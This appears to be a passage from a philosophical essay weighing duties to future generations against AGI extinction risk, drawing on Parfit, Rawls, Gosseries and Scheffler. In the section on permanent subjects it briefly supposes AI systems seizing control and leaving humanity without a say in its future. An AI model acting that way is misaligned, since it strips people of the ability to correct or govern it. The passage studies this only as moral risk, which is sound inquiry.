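Parfit thought the lost future would be by far the worst part of human extinction. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expects most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much bigger, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

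With today's population, the war that kills 99% would leave 82 million survivors. Suppose that their descendants recover, and that 100 million people are born each year for a million years. That makes 100 trillion people, about 12,000 for every person now alive. If their lives count equally, a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 82 million present lives and a trillion future ones. Longtermists such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority, later developed this argument. Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today, and including future generations would favour a much longer wait for safety.

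The result depends on giving distant lives full weight. If we discounted them by 1% a year, the 100 trillion future people would count for only about ten billion, not many more than are alive now. But the same discount implies that one death today matters as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, and both Rawls and Parfit reject giving people less weight merely because they live later. It's more reasonable to allow for the chance that humanity will die out anyway. If other dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, we could expect about 10,000 more years and a trillion more people, which is still about 120 for every person now alive.

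Parfit's view explains why extinction would be a special kind of disaster, but adding up welfare in this way can be very demanding. Gosseries notes that utilitarianism may require every generation to save for the next, so that nobody ever enjoys the savings. Adding up welfare can also justify endangering people today. Suppose AGI had a 1% chance of killing everyone now but would remove a 2% chance of extinction in the 23rd century. Building it could increase expected total welfare, although nobody alive today would gain any safety in return for the risk.

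Some ways of valuing the future are less demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an obligation not to wilfully destroy what earlier people left us, or the conditions that make long-term projects possible. We would owe this to past and present people, such as a scientist who spends her career on a cure she will not live to see. AI developers are risking humanity's future rather than trying to end it, so the obligation would have to cover recklessness as well as wilful destruction to apply to them.

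The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many of our activities would lose their value if we knew that nobody would come after us. In that sense future people already do something for us, which looks like reciprocity. But it offers little protection against a sudden catastrophe, because we would go on expecting successors and enjoying the benefit until the day it happened.

### Permanent subjects or no people at all

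Humanity could survive an AGI catastrophe. A small group might use AGI to rule permanently, or AI systems might take control and keep people alive but give them no say in their future. Billions of people would still be born, and they could be worse off than we are in ways they could never correct.

Under Rawls's theory, this is clearly wrong because it would permanently destroy just institutions. Indirect reciprocity rules it out less reliably. Gosseries sets aside the composition of what we pass on and considers only its total size, so a dictatorship that left its subjects very rich might meet the requirement. Whether the dictatorship violates its subjects' rights depends on where we set the threshold for what people are owed. Subjects who have food, health and shelter have no complaint if that is all they are owed, but they all have one if they are owed a say in how they live. The non-identity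 problem does not defeat that complaint.

Suppose a lab has to choose between an AGI design with a 1% chance of killing everyone and one with a 1% chance of creating a comfortable but permanent dictatorship that kills nobody. For people alive today, the dictatorship is probably the lesser danger, since the other design means 82 million expected deaths. Expected total welfare is also higher with the risk of dictatorship, provided that its subjects' lives are worth living. But someone who cared only about the rights of people not yet born would choose the risk of extinction, because people who never exist can't have their rights violated. That conclusion is hard to believe, which suggests that rights cannot be our only reason to care about the future.

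If a flaw in today's AI systems killed everyone in 2150, hardly anyone alive today would be among the victims. The victims would have done nothing to endanger us, so the risk we imposed on them would be as one-sided as any in this dispute, but they would have no way to collect damages from us.

For a catastrophe in the next few decades, the complaint against developers doesn't depend on any of these theories about future generations. Even someone who thinks we owe nothing to the unborn can object on behalf of children alive today. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. They do nothing comparable to endanger an AI lab, and a 1% risk of extinction is a 1% chance of death for each of them.

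Counting future generations changes the verdict mainly when existing people have no complaint. Suppose every person alive, fully informed and under no pressure, agreed to a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing. Fletcher's test would give none of them a claim, and Finneron-Burns would have little to object to. Parfit would still count a trillion lost lives. Reciprocity provides no objection to the gamble, so anyone who thinks it would be wrong needs a principle like Parfit's or a duty to preserve what we inherited.
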